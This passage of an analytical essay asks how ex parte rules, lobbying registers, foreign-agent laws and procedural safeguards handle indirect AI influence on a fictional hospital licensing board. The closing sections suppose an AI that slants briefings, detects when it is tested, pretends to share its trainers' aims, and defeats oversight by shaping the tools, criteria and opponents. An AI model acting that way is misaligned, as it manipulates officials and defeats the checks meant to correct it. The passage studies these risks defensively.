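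Requiring real names would deter many bots, but it would also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A nurse at a pilot hospital might report a missed diagnosis only if her employer couldn't identify her. Schroeder and colleagues propose letting people verify that they are real and then post anonymously. This would help the nurse if she trusted whoever held the records, though many people have no official identification to verify themselves with.

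They also warn that governments could use such rules selectively. The danger is greatest when officials police speech about their own decisions. A board that can have "coordinated" posts about its licensing decision removed could use that power against the company's bots, but also against a patients' group that had organised openly to criticise it.

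## How do lobbying and private-contact laws treat go-betweens?

People used go-betweens to influence officials long before chatbots existed, and lawmakers have responded in several ways. Some laws forbid private contact while a case is pending. Others allow contact but require paid lobbyists to register, and courts occasionally isolate the decision-makers. Many of these rules cover more than the fictional board's contact limit, which protects its nine members but not their staff. But most of them work only if someone can find a person who knew about the contact or intended it.

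### Private contact during a formal case

The main American rule on ex parte contact is section 557(d) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1976. It applies when a federal agency must hold a formal hearing before deciding a matter, as with some licence applications. The fictional board is a state body and would follow state law, but the federal rule shows how lawmakers can write a contact limit that covers go-betweens.

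An "interested person" outside the agency may not "make or knowingly cause to be made" a private communication about the merits of the case. If the hospital company asked a friendly professor to phone a board member, the company would break this rule even though it never spoke to her. The ban also covers communications to any employee who "is or may reasonably be expected to be involved in the decisional process", which would include the briefing author and an aide who advises on the licence. These employees may not raise the merits privately with the company either.

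Anyone who receives a prohibited message must put it on the public record, along with any reply and a note of anything said aloud. Opponents can then read the argument and answer it. The agency can also require a party that knowingly broke the rule to explain why it shouldn't lose its case as a result. The ban starts no later than the announcement of the hearing, or earlier for anyone who knows the announcement is coming.

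### A dinner during the air traffic controllers' strike

American air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981. The three members of the Federal Labor Relations Authority then had to decide whether to strip the controllers' union, PATCO, of its right to represent them. Before they decided, Albert Shanker, the president of a teachers' union, invited one of the three, Applewhaite, to dinner. They were friends, and for most of the evening they talked about other things. In the last fifteen minutes, Shanker argued that taking away a union's right to represent workers was too harsh a punishment for a strike.

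The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the dinner in *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. FLRA* (1982). Shanker said he was not an "interested person" because he wasn't a party to the case. The judges disagreed, because Congress meant the term to cover anyone whose interest is greater than the general public's. Shanker had already made the argument he gave Applewhaite at dinner on national television and in newspaper columns. The judges didn't object to those public statements, but they were astonished that he saw nothing wrong with the dinner. The ex parte rule therefore left him free to influence Applewhaite through the press.

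The court still let the Authority's decision stand. Under its earlier cases, improper contact makes a decision voidable, meaning judges may cancel it but don't have to. They consider how serious the contact was, whether it may have changed the outcome, and whether the party behind it benefited. They also ask whether opponents had a chance to answer what was said, and whether repeating the proceedings would achieve anything. After the dinner, Applewhaite spent over two weeks looking for a milder penalty but voted to revoke the union's status. Shanker's side had lost, and the union had already made his arguments in the open proceedings.

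In the same case, a staff lawyer brought Applewhaite a memo on the legal question and discussed it while the Authority's general counsel, who was prosecuting the union, was in the room. The court considered this accidental and harmless. Transportation Secretary Andrew Lewis also phoned Applewhaite to ask for a quick decision. Applewhaite interrupted him and said Lewis would have to file a written motion. The Federal Aviation Administration filed one that afternoon, the union answered it, and the members decided the matter from those filings. The court regarded this as exactly the right result, since a private request had become a public one that the other side could oppose.

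Establishing what had happened took an FBI investigation and a two-week hearing, and was possible only because the people involved remembered a dinner and some phone calls. If the hospital system's argument reached a member in an aide's memo, there might be no comparable event to ask about. A judge could still assess two of the court's considerations without relying on anyone's memory: whether the company had won, and whether its opponents had been able to answer the argument.

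### Looser rules for general policy

Agencies have more freedom when they make general policy. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a limit that the Environmental Protection Agency had set on sulphur dioxide from power plants. The public comment period closed in January 1979 and the agency issued the rule in June. In between, it met the president, a senator and coal industry representatives, among others. The Environmental Defense Fund argued that these contacts made the rule unlawful.

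The judges disagreed because they thought unelected officials who make policy should stay open to the people it affects. Isolation makes sense when an agency acts like a court, for example by choosing between private parties who want the same valuable privilege. A licence for one company is much closer to such a choice than to a national pollution limit, so the hospital case probably calls for the stricter approach.

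The Clean Air Act also controlled the contacts by forbidding the agency to base its rule on information outside the public docket. The agency had to put centrally relevant documents into the docket. The court inferred that it might sometimes have to summarise conversations there too, because otherwise people could avoid the requirement by phoning instead of writing. But the agency itself decides what is centrally relevant.

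The agency hadn't recorded its meeting with the president, and the court allowed this too. The judges admitted that private pressure from a president could lead to a different rule that the docket supported equally well, and that courts couldn't prevent this. An AI could have the same effect. If the evidence on the hospital system could reasonably support either a yes or a no, a private conversation with the system could decide which one a member chose, and the docket would still support the decision.

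The court drew on a law review article that distinguished two kinds of record. A procedural record contains whatever the rules admit, while a historical record contains whatever the decision-maker considered. Congress chose a procedural record for clean air rules. A historical record would have required judges to work out what influenced the agency. An aide's private chat with the hospital system would belong in a historical record but probably not in a procedural one.

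The Environmental Defense Fund also complained of pressure from Senator Byrd, who had worried about the effect on coal. The court would have overturned the rule only if the pressure was meant to make the agency consider factors that the law didn't make relevant, and had affected the decision. In an earlier case, the irrelevant factor was money for Washington's subway, which a congressman had threatened to withhold unless the transportation secretary approved a bridge. Under the court's test, an AI could press relevant arguments about diagnostic accuracy, however persistently, but playing on a member's fear for her own family would be harder to defend.

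### Lobbying registers

Lobbying registers allow contact but require paid persuaders to disclose whom they work for, so a lot depends on which activities count.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act, in *Title 2* of the U.S. Code, covers messages sent to certain officials on behalf of a client. In Congress, these officials include members and everyone who works for a member or a committee, so an email to an aide counts. In the executive branch, they include White House staff, senior appointees and people in policy-making posts, but generally not the career civil servants who write many of the briefings.

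Research and planning count as lobbying activities if they are meant for use in a lobbying contact. Appeals to the public don't count as lobbying contacts, so a company could pay for articles urging thousands of people to write to Congress without having to register for that work.

AI could distort the time test in the Act's definition of a lobbyist. Suppose a lobbyist works 100 hours for a client in a quarter, including 5 hours talking to congressional aides and 20 preparing for those conversations. Lobbying takes 25% of her time, above the 20% threshold, so she counts as a lobbyist. If an AI cuts her preparation to 5 hours, lobbying takes 10 of her 85 hours, or about 12%. She no longer meets the definition, although the aides hear from her just as often and her arguments may be better.

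Canada's *Lobbying Act* (1988) is broader and covers contact with any federal employee, including the staff of members of parliament. A consultant who arranges a meeting for a client has to register even if he says nothing about the client's case. Lobbyists must also disclose "grass-roots communication", meaning appeals to the public to put direct pressure on officials. Canada's early rules did not require firms that lobbied only indirectly to register, according to *The Lobbyists Registration Act*, a study of the country's first lobbying law.

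Canada's Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying takes the view in *Applicability of the Lobbying Act to Grass-roots Communications* that paid campaigners may have to register even if they never approach an official. JD Supra's *Grass roots lobbying interpretation* explains that this applies to people with "significant involvement" in a campaign. The consultant who organised 20,000 emails for the gas heater vote in California would probably have had to register if the emails had gone to a Canadian federal agency.

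Canada also measures lobbying by human effort. Since January 2026, organisations have had to register once their employees together spend eight hours lobbying in any four-week period, according to Mondaq's *Surge in federal lobbying registrations projected with lowered registration threshold*. An employee might need only an hour to set up a system that sends ten thousand tailored appeals. The campaign group Democracy Watch objects that only paid lobbyists have to register. A client can pay someone for "strategic advice" while that person lobbies for free. A client could also buy the advice from an AI company and have unpaid supporters do the lobbying.

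The EU's Transparency Register covers activities that aim to influence EU policy, including communication campaigns, position papers and contributions to public consultations (Wired-Gov, *Agreement on a Mandatory Transparency Register*). The European Parliament welcomed this approach because it includes indirect lobbying (European Parliament, *Parliament approves new rules for a common mandatory Transparency Register*).

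Under the agreement's text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), each institution decides which kinds of access require registration. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2021/929* (2021), for example, requires lobbyists to register before certain contacts with the staff of the Council's secretariat. But according to Parltrack, members of the Parliament regretted that the agreement covers only the institutions' most senior staff. The European system may therefore miss a chat with a junior aide, which the American system covers, but it does include the paid public campaigns that American rules leave out.

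### Acting for a foreign government

Laws on foreign influence focus more on go-betweens, because a government hiding its role usually acts through someone else. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers people who try to influence American officials or the public for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or political party. It applies whether they act directly or through another person. Those covered must register, report their activities, and label the material they distribute.

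Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme has been in force since 1 July 2025. Anyone directed by a foreign state to try to influence politics in the UK, or to arrange for others to do so, must register the arrangement. Such attempts include approaches to ministers and MPs, and public campaigns that don't make the state's role clear. A stricter tier, which began with Russia and Iran, covers almost any activity that the listed states direct.

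The two laws differ in how much control the foreign government must have. The American law includes people who act at its request. The British scheme requires direction, so a polite request with no money or power behind it isn't enough. Either law could apply to a public relations firm that a foreign ministry hires to place AI-written articles in newspapers, but not to an aide who innocently repeats an answer from a foreign company's chatbot, because she isn't acting for the company or its government.

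### Why courts rarely lock up juries

A judge who sequesters a jury closes nearly every route of outside influence at once, without needing to know who might try to influence the jurors or why. Jurors stay in a hotel, away from their families and the internet, while court officers monitor their calls and remove news about the case.

This is possible because jurors are supposed to learn about the case only in the courtroom, where both sides hear the same evidence and can answer it. Sequestration therefore resembles Rushby's channel control, with the courtroom as the only permitted channel. AI can still influence the trial through a lawyer or expert witness who prepared with a chatbot, but the other side can question what they present.

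Sequestration also puts a heavy burden on jurors. In O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, the jury lived in a hotel for about nine months. Many jurors once refused to come to court because of a dispute about their guards. By the end, the judge had dismissed ten of the original 24 jurors and alternates. Courts therefore rarely use sequestration, and often only for the deliberations.

Public officials would be even harder to isolate, because they have other decisions to make and their constituents have a right to talk to them. The licensing board could take away its members' phones for an afternoon while they deliberated, but the members would already have read their aides' memos.

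### When the sender is an AI

The rules differ in how they treat indirect contact, what someone must know or intend, and what happens next.

| Rule | Indirect contact it covers | Knowledge or purpose that matters | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ex parte rule | Causing someone else to make the contact | Knowing that you are causing it | Ban, then disclosure and a chance to reply |
| US lobbying law | Preparation for direct contact | Preparing material for use in a contact | Registration |
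| Canadian lobbying law | Arranging meetings, paid appeals to the public | Trying to get the public to press officials | Registration |
| EU register | Campaigns and other indirect lobbying | Aiming to influence policy | Registration, required for some access |
| US foreign agents law | Acting through another person | Intending or expecting to influence policy | Registration and labels |
| UK foreign influence scheme | Arranging for others to act | Acting to influence politics at a state's direction | Registration |
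| Jury sequestration | Nearly all outside contact | None | Isolation |

None of these laws treats an AI system as a person who could register or pay a fine. The American lobbying law defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client employs or retains for pay, and the Canadian duty on consultants also applies to individuals who are paid for their work.

If the hospital company tells its system to email the board's staff about the licence, the ex parte rule would clearly apply to the company. The lobbying law would be less effective against a similar campaign aimed at Congress. The emails could count as lobbying contacts, but the company needs to register only if it has a lobbyist, and software doesn't qualify as one. Regulators might treat the employee who runs the system as the lobbyist. But to qualify, she would have to spend at least 20% of her time for the company on lobbying, and running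 the system might take her only ten minutes a day.

It would be harder to hold the company responsible if the system emailed the staff without being asked. In section 557(d), "knowingly" applies to causing a communication but not to making one. If a judge treated the email as the company's own, like a letter on its letterhead, the company would have broken the rule even if it knew nothing about the email. If the judge decided that the company had merely caused the email, it would have broken the rule only if it knew. Either way, the company could lose its case because of the email only if it had acted knowingly.

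On the second reading, the staff wouldn't have to disclose the email either, because the duty to disclose covers only prohibited messages. The board could improve its position by telling the company what the system was doing. If the company then left the system running unchanged, it would struggle to argue that it hadn't expected the next email.

Excluding AI from the legal definition of "person" can make this problem worse. If a law forbids persons to contact officials, the exclusion would exempt the AI from the ban. California's SB 1159 avoids this because the laws it amends give rights to persons.

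Lawmakers could instead make operators responsible for everything their systems send, whether or not the operators knew about it. This would settle the argument about knowledge without requiring anyone to decide whether an AI can intend something. But the company would then be liable whenever an aide asked its chatbot about the licence, so it would probably make the system refuse all such questions, including one about the four missed diagnoses. The rule would also be of little use against an operator nobody could trace.

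### When the aide doesn't know

Suppose an aide copies a paragraph from a consultant's report into her memo, and neither she nor the member knows that the hospital system wrote it. The aide hasn't broken the ex parte rule, because she works for the board and her memo is internal. If the company had arranged for the consultant to send her that paragraph privately, it would have knowingly caused the contact. She would then have to put the paragraph on the record, but she would have no way of knowing that. If the consultant used the system on his own initiative and has no interest in the licence, nobody has broken the rule.

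Lobbying law wouldn't help her much either. The American Act exempts public officials acting in their official capacity, including government employees like her. *2 USC 1609* gives covered federal officials a right to ask anyone who lobbies them in person or by phone which client they represent. The official would learn who was paying the lobbyist but not which software had written his talking points.

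If the aide asks the hospital system about the licence herself, the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts its written answer, because an official asked for the information. Section 557(d), the ex parte rule, has no such exemption, and the company clearly has an interest in the case, so the answer could still be a prohibited communication. Her question could be one too if she discussed the merits in it, because the rule also covers what staff tell interested persons. A court would have to decide whether talking to a company's product counts as talking to the company.

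The ex parte rule wouldn't apply if she used a summariser from an unrelated firm with no stake in the licence, even if the summariser ran on the same model. The other laws wouldn't cover an unintended slant either, because nobody would be lobbying or acting for a foreign government.

### Proposals to bring AI into these laws

As of late 2026, no known proposal would extend ex parte rules or lobbying registers to AI systems themselves. The closest proposal concerns the AI that agencies use. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that when an agency uses AI in a decision, the record should include a dossier on the system, covering its purpose, how the agency tested and monitored it, and which version was in use. He notes that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, of which 445 were "high-impact".

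Caputo would also require agencies to go through a formal process before making some model updates, because he would treat those updates as changes to the rule the system applies. Judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI tools. He expects these audits to take fewer resources than checking every decision separately, because one evaluation can often cover many decisions.

The proposal would help with the slanted summariser that the contact laws miss, although it isn't about lobbying. If the board had such a dossier, the nurses' union could find out which summariser the staff had used and test it for a slant, without having to prove that anyone had intended the slant or known about it. But the dossier would cover only systems that the board knew its staff were using, so it would omit a chatbot on an aide's own phone and the AI that helped the company's lobbyist prepare.

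## Which procedural safeguards still work when the influence is indirect?

Like a contact log, a dossier on the board's AI tools leaves out any AI that nobody knows about. Other safeguards don't depend on knowing about the AI. We can compare them by asking four questions about each. Must someone know that the AI is the source? Does the safeguard apply at the decision, where all the routes of influence meet? Does it still work if the AI has persuaded the people who run it? How much speed, openness and useful information does it sacrifice?

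The answers below are judgements about the nine-member licensing board, and some would be different for a legislature.

| Safeguard | Must someone know the AI is the source? | Does it act at the decision? | Does it hold if its operators are persuaded? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact log | Yes | No | Mostly, since old entries remain | Some record-keeping |
| AI label | Yes | No | Yes, if automatic | Very little |
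| General warning about AI persuasion | No | No | Partly | May weaken good arguments too |
| Identity or personhood check | It must establish who sent the message | No | Yes, if automatic | Privacy, and some lost participation |
| Source tracing | No | Just before it | Yes, if others can repeat it | Staff time |
| Separate briefing teams | No | Just before it | Yes, unless all the teams are persuaded | Two or three times the work |
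| Appointed opponent | No | Yes, if heard before the vote | Only if the opponent isn't persuaded | Time, and access to data |
| Human review of AI drafts | Yes | No | No | Staff time |
| Criteria fixed in advance | No | Yes | Partly, since departures are visible | May exclude new facts |
| Record open to reply | No | Yes | Partly, since opponents can still object | Delay and less candour |
| Delay | No | Yes | Partly, since persuasion fades | Good decisions come late |
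| Refusal by default, supermajority | No | Yes | Only if enough members resist | Blocks good proposals |
| Random or rotating deciders | No | Yes | Only if most of those chosen resist | Less experience |

### Logs, labels and warnings

A contact log is worth keeping because it takes little effort and gives an inspector somewhere to start. The board could extend it by asking staff to note any AI they consulted about the licence, but this would depend on them remembering and being honest.

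Labelling messages as AI-written, which is meant to make readers more careful, did not significantly reduce their persuasive effect in one experiment. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved people's support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label's effect, compared with no label, rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points.

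Disbelief can't explain this, since 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. But the word "expert" may have reassured some of them, and the researchers deliberately chose issues on which few people had firm opinions. They also ran the experiment in July 2024, when people had less experience with chatbots.

Other experiments have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. This may not contradict the result from Gallegos and colleagues, because people can call an argument weak and still shift their views towards its conclusion. The board should care more about that shift than about how people rate the argument.

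A label may also tell people what they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. In both groups, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI. The chatbot moved a third group by only 6.3 points when they also saw its instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

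Disclosing the instructions therefore seems much more useful than a label, but it depends on an honest operator. The company has a reason to be vague, because people who saw the instructions also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even those disclosures wouldn't expose the summariser's unintended slant, because nobody instructed it to favour anything.

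A general warning doesn't need the operator's help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the model would take made no significant difference. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

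These results look better than those for slanted writing assistants, where warnings didn't prevent the shift. Perhaps people find it easier to discount an argument they are reading than a suggestion they are turning into their own sentence. If so, the board should warn aides about chatbots but shouldn't rely on a warning to make a slanted writing assistant safe.

A warning to an aide can protect a member who never sees it. If the warning halves a 13-point shift in the aide's view, and her memo passes on half of the remaining shift, the member's view shifts by about 3 points instead of 6.5. Nobody has tested how much of the shift passes from aide to member. The experiments also used only chatbots instructed to persuade, so the warning might make the aide discount a sound finding as heavily as an attempt to persuade her.

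Labels, by contrast, disappear when the aide rewrites the chatbot's answer in her own words. The board could require a label on her memo, but AlgorithmWatch asks what readers are supposed to do with such labels and argues that telling them to "be aware" isn't a safeguard. It would be more useful to record which tool the aide used, what she asked, and which claims came from the answer, so that the member could ask for a source that didn't come from that tool.

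### Checking that a person sent the message

Identity checks can stop forged letters, but many people don't want to show a passport to comment on a licence. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prove that you are a real person without revealing who you are.

An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. Getting one requires an offline step, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document, which an AI can't complete by itself. When the person uses a website, they can prove cryptographically that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The site can limit each holder to one account, and neither the site nor the issuer can track the person's activity elsewhere.

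Such a credential system limits how many separate comments one person can send. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one. With five issuers, one person could hold five credentials, and a campaign sending 20,000 separate comments would need at least 4,000 people. It might pay people to lend their credentials. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had already noted that cheap labour could get around checks of this kind. Regular renewal would make lending harder but wouldn't end it.

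The credential wouldn't expose the letter forged in Ms Adams's name, because it hides the holder's identity and would show only that the sender is a real person, which the forger is. It would stop him only from sending a thousand such letters. To catch him, the board would also need proof of the sender's name.

Proof that a person is behind a message also doesn't show who wrote it. World, a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, now lets them delegate their verified status to AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. A website could use this to limit how many agents act for one person. But the board would have to know that an AI might have written an argument submitted with a valid credential. Ms Clark, whom the hospital system persuaded, would also pass any of these checks honestly.

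### Tracing claims to their sources

Source tracing works whether or not anybody suspects an AI. A checker lists the factual claims in a memo, finds the document where each one originated, and reads it to see whether it supports the claim. If six people repeat one press release, the checker finds one source instead of six.

The main drawback is the time it takes. Checking a memo with 37 claims, at ten minutes each, would take more than six hours. The board could check a random sample of ten instead. If seven of the 37 are false, the sample has a 91% chance of including at least one of them. If the sample turns up a false claim, somebody should check the rest.

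Caputo similarly proposes that the explanations AI systems give in government should cite specific evidence, and that somebody should check those citations against the record. He also argues that verifying an answer generally takes less work than producing it. An AI tool can help find the right page faster, but a person should still read the page itself, because a second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake.

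Tracing doesn't catch facts the memo omits, such as the four missed diagnoses. The checker should therefore also start from the hospitals' records and look for important facts the memo left out. This takes more judgement, and someone who already favours the licence may do it badly. Such bias is less of a problem when checking a citation, because a critic with the same document can repeat the check.

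### Separate teams and sincere opponents

A second briefing team can reveal an omission that nobody thought to look for. Suppose the first team's memo lists only statewide approval or refusal, and the second team's also lists a licence limited to ten hospitals. Even a member who knows nothing about diagnostic software can ask why the lists differ.

The teams should work from the same evidence without discussing it until both have finished. Giving them chatbots from different companies helps somewhat, but leading models share many errors. Having one team write its first draft without AI would probably help more. A board with two employees doesn't have enough staff to do this for every decision, so it might do it only for licences that affect the whole state.

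Appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to criticise a plan, takes fewer resources. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with the process, which may be one reason committees so often choose consensus.

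Sincere opposition seems to work better still. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared people who sincerely disagreed with their group with people assigned to disagree. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas. The study used small laboratory groups, so the result may not hold for public bodies under pressure from an applicant. Still, the board would do well to offer the role to the nurses' union before assigning it to an aide who likes the system, and to give the union the same data the company has.

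Researchers have also tested AI systems as opponents in debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. A tool marked which quotations came from the text, so the debate included a simple form of source tracing.

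How much debate helps a judge depends on the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with weaker models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

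The board often lacks information that the company has, so the favourable case is relevant. But the reading questions had correct answers, while for the licence the board must also choose how much risk to accept. Two copies of one model might also both omit the four missed diagnoses, and a debate can't correct an error that neither side has the knowledge or a reason to raise.

### When human review is only a formality

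Many government guidelines call for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review what an AI produces. AlgorithmWatch objects that a reviewer could technically meet this requirement by skimming the output and approving it. Britain's AI Playbook tells officials to review and validate AI outputs, but it assumes that reviewers can tell what the AI contributed, which they often can't do when an aide has rewritten the memo.

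Even a careful reviewer usually sees one memo at a time. If five aides' memos all play down the same risk, each may look reasonable by itself. AlgorithmWatch therefore wants safeguards that compare AI use across people.

Caputo suggests measuring whether reviewers use their judgement. A supervisor could check how long they spend on each case and how often they reject the AI's recommendation. Suppose the AI has an independent 5% chance of making a serious mistake in each case, and a reviewer should catch every one. The chance of no mistakes in 20 cases is 36%, so a reviewer with no rejections may have had nothing to reject. In 100 cases the chance is only 0.6%, so a perfect record of agreement would be suspicious.

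Rejections don't prove good judgement, since a reviewer who knows the rejection target could meet it by rejecting a few cases at random. The board could instead put known errors into practice files and count how many the reviewer finds. For important decisions, Caputo would also require reviewers to give their own reasons for approval. A reviewer who has been persuaded will already have reasons, so this requirement works better against laziness than against a convincing slant.

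### Fixed criteria, an open record and delay

Before the company applies, the board could publish the standard of evidence it will require, such as independent results from at least five rural hospitals and a maximum rate of missed diagnoses. An aide who has come to admire the system could still argue that the company meets the standard, but she couldn't quietly replace it with patient satisfaction.

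Fixed criteria protect the board only if the persuader did not help write them. A system that helped draft the criteria a year earlier might never need to influence the vote. The criteria can also exclude something important that nobody foresaw, so the board should be able to depart from them as long as it publishes its reasons and lets others respond before it votes.

An open decision record is useful for the same reason as the rules on ex parte contact. Both let people who have reasons to challenge a private argument see it and respond. If the system persuades all nine members but not the nurses' union, the union can still point out the missing data. If the members ignore the objection, a court or a reporter can see that in the record.

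Caputo's proposed dossier would add evidence about the AI tools behind the decision, including whether a human reviews each output and whether reviewers use their discretion. Opponents could challenge a decision on the grounds that the agency had tested a tool badly or ignored a known failure. He would also involve outside government auditors, since an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots.

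He suggests that agencies could use AI to group public comments by the issues they raise. Identical letters would count as evidence that people care about an issue, but not as independent technical evidence. This is a sensible way to read 20,000 emails about a licence, but the board would have to test the grouping tool too, since it could hide an unusual but important objection.

Procedural safeguards can take a lot of time and work. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision to the American limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years to change one number and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. A public record can also discourage a nurse from reporting a mistake at her hospital. The board could accept her report confidentially and publish the substance without her name, although opponents would then find it harder to test what she said.

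Delay gives opponents time to reply and lets the effect of a conversation with an AI fade. But an aide's memo will read the same after the delay, so the board should then ask someone else to prepare the final briefing from the record instead of recirculating the memo. A persuader can also use the extra weeks, and patients in a rural hospital may have to wait longer for a diagnosis.

### How many votes, and from whom?

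Supermajorities make it harder to win a licence by persuading a few members. How much harder depends on where the members get their information. Suppose that the persuader sways each member with probability 0.4, and that anyone it doesn't sway votes no. If the members are independent, the probability of at least *k* votes for the licence is

Σ C(9, *i*) × 0.4ⁱ × 0.6⁹⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to 9

where C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of nine. This gives 27% for a majority of five and 2.5% for seven votes.

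If all nine voters rely on one briefing, and the persuader has a 40% chance of swaying its author, then either all nine vote yes or none does. The chance that the vote passes is therefore 40% whether the rule requires five, seven or nine votes.

Separate briefing teams fall between these extremes. In the table, each of three teams briefs three members, who follow its advice.

| Where members get their information | Chance of five votes | Chance of seven votes |
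|---|---|---|
| Nine independent sources | 27% | 2.5% |
| Three independent teams | 35% | 6.4% |
| Three teams with a correlation of 0.56 | 38% | 25% |
| One briefing | 40% | 40% |

Combining three independent teams with a seven-vote rule reduces the risk from 40% to 6.4%, because the persuader then has to sway all three teams. Adding teams barely helps if decisions need only a simple majority, and requiring a supermajority doesn't help at all if there is only one briefing.

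The third row uses the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured between the errors of three leading models. It assumes that a common cause makes all three teams reach the same conclusion 56% of the time, and that they are otherwise independent. Human teams wouldn't copy their chatbots so closely, but if they did, most of the protection would disappear, because a supermajority protects the board only to the extent that its members' information is independent.

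Requiring seven votes also blocks some good proposals. If the licence is sound and each member independently recognises this with probability 0.8, a majority approves it 98% of the time, but at least seven members do so only 74% of the time. The rule also protects only against influence in favour of approval. A rival company that wants the licence refused needs to sway five members under majority voting, but only three if approval takes seven votes. With the same 0.4 chance of swaying each member, its chance of success rises from 27% to 77%.

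Refusal by default has the same bias. It makes sense where a wrong approval would be hard to reverse and a wrong refusal would do little harm. But a hospital with no radiologist could reasonably consider a wrong refusal the worse mistake.

Choosing the voters at random makes it harder to target them. Suppose the board draws nine members from a pool of 45 on the morning of the vote. If a persuader has won over five people in the pool, the chance that all five are among the nine is about 1 in 9,700. To expect a majority of the nine, the persuader would have to win over more than half the pool.

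But a chatbot that all 45 people use reaches the members no matter who is chosen. New members may know little about diagnostic software and so depend more on the permanent staff. Random selection could then move influence from the members to the briefing author, who is easier to find. Rotating members over several years would preserve more experience, but a persuader could see who would serve next.

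### How the board could test itself

The board could test whether a tool affects its recommendations by assigning the tool at random. It might take 40 closed cases and have two teams brief each one. A coin toss for each case would decide which team used the popular summariser and which worked without AI. Neither team would see the other's memo or the original decision.

Suppose the teams disagree on 15 cases, and the memo written with the summariser favours approval in 12 of them. If the tool had no slant, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen about 3.5% of the time. That result would justify a larger test before anyone used the summariser on the hospital licence, though it wouldn't prove that the tool is slanted.

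The board should compare the content of the memos as well as their final recommendations, because a summariser might drop the option of a limited licence from every memo without changing the balance between approval and refusal. The board could count the options and risks in each memo and check how many claims can be traced to primary evidence.

The same method can compare two briefing teams or two chatbots. A comparison between chatbots should include a team without AI, because otherwise it would miss a slant that both chatbots share. Some of the old cases should have known outcomes, such as how often an approved system later failed, so that the board can learn which set of recommendations was better and not only that they differ.

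The board could check whether a system favours its own maker by giving it two copies of an application that differ only in the company's name. Different recommendations would be a warning sign, although a company's safety record can justify treating it differently. Testing on old cases can't rule out a bias that appears only in the live application, and a capable system might detect that it is being tested.

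Testing on live decisions would take much longer if each case got only one briefing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 50% to 60%, the board would need nearly 400 cases in each group, though several agencies could pool their results to reach that number. Testing on closed cases is also fairer, because no applicant's licence depends on a random choice of tool.

### Would officials lose good advice?

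The people who know most about a diagnostic system usually work for the company that sells it, and the system may find errors that they have missed. A board that treats all advice from either source as a threat will make worse decisions. Isolating the board also gives its remaining advisers more power, and they may be biased or wrong.

This objection is strong against a broad ban on contact but much weaker against an open record, which still lets the company submit the system's findings. Members could also question the system, but only at a recorded hearing.

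These safeguards would still have drawbacks. Experts speak more carefully in public, a patient group may not have time to respond, and every additional check delays useful advice as well as bad. The board should therefore reserve the slowest safeguards for decisions that affect many people or are hard to reverse. For a small change to an existing licence, checking a few claims and publishing the memo might be enough.

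### Could procedure hold against a far more capable AI?

A much more capable persuader would undermine the assumptions behind these safeguards. It could supply the tools that all three teams use, help write the criteria, and give the appointed opponent a weak objection that sounds strong. The board would follow every rule and believe it had three independent briefings, but its real risk would be back at 40%.

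Such a system might also need only one success. If each attempt independently had a 2.5% chance of working, 40 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Officials have to stay careful throughout, and those who slow down to check may fall behind rivals who trust the AI and get good results for months.

On this view, it would be better to make sure that the AI doesn't want to mislead officials in the first place. Caputo partly agrees. He argues that much administrative procedure exists because we can't verify what human officials are trying to do, so agencies could drop some of it for an AI whose aims researchers could verify. But he says the methods are still at an early stage and lists ways they fail, such as when a system only pretends to share its trainers' aims.

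Even if the AI had good aims, there would still be a human persuader. An AI that did exactly what the company wanted, honestly and legally, would still argue for the company's licence. Someone also has to decide whether an AI's aims are good enough to trust it. If the people deciding rely on the AI's own account, they need independent evidence and sincere opponents even more than the licensing board does.

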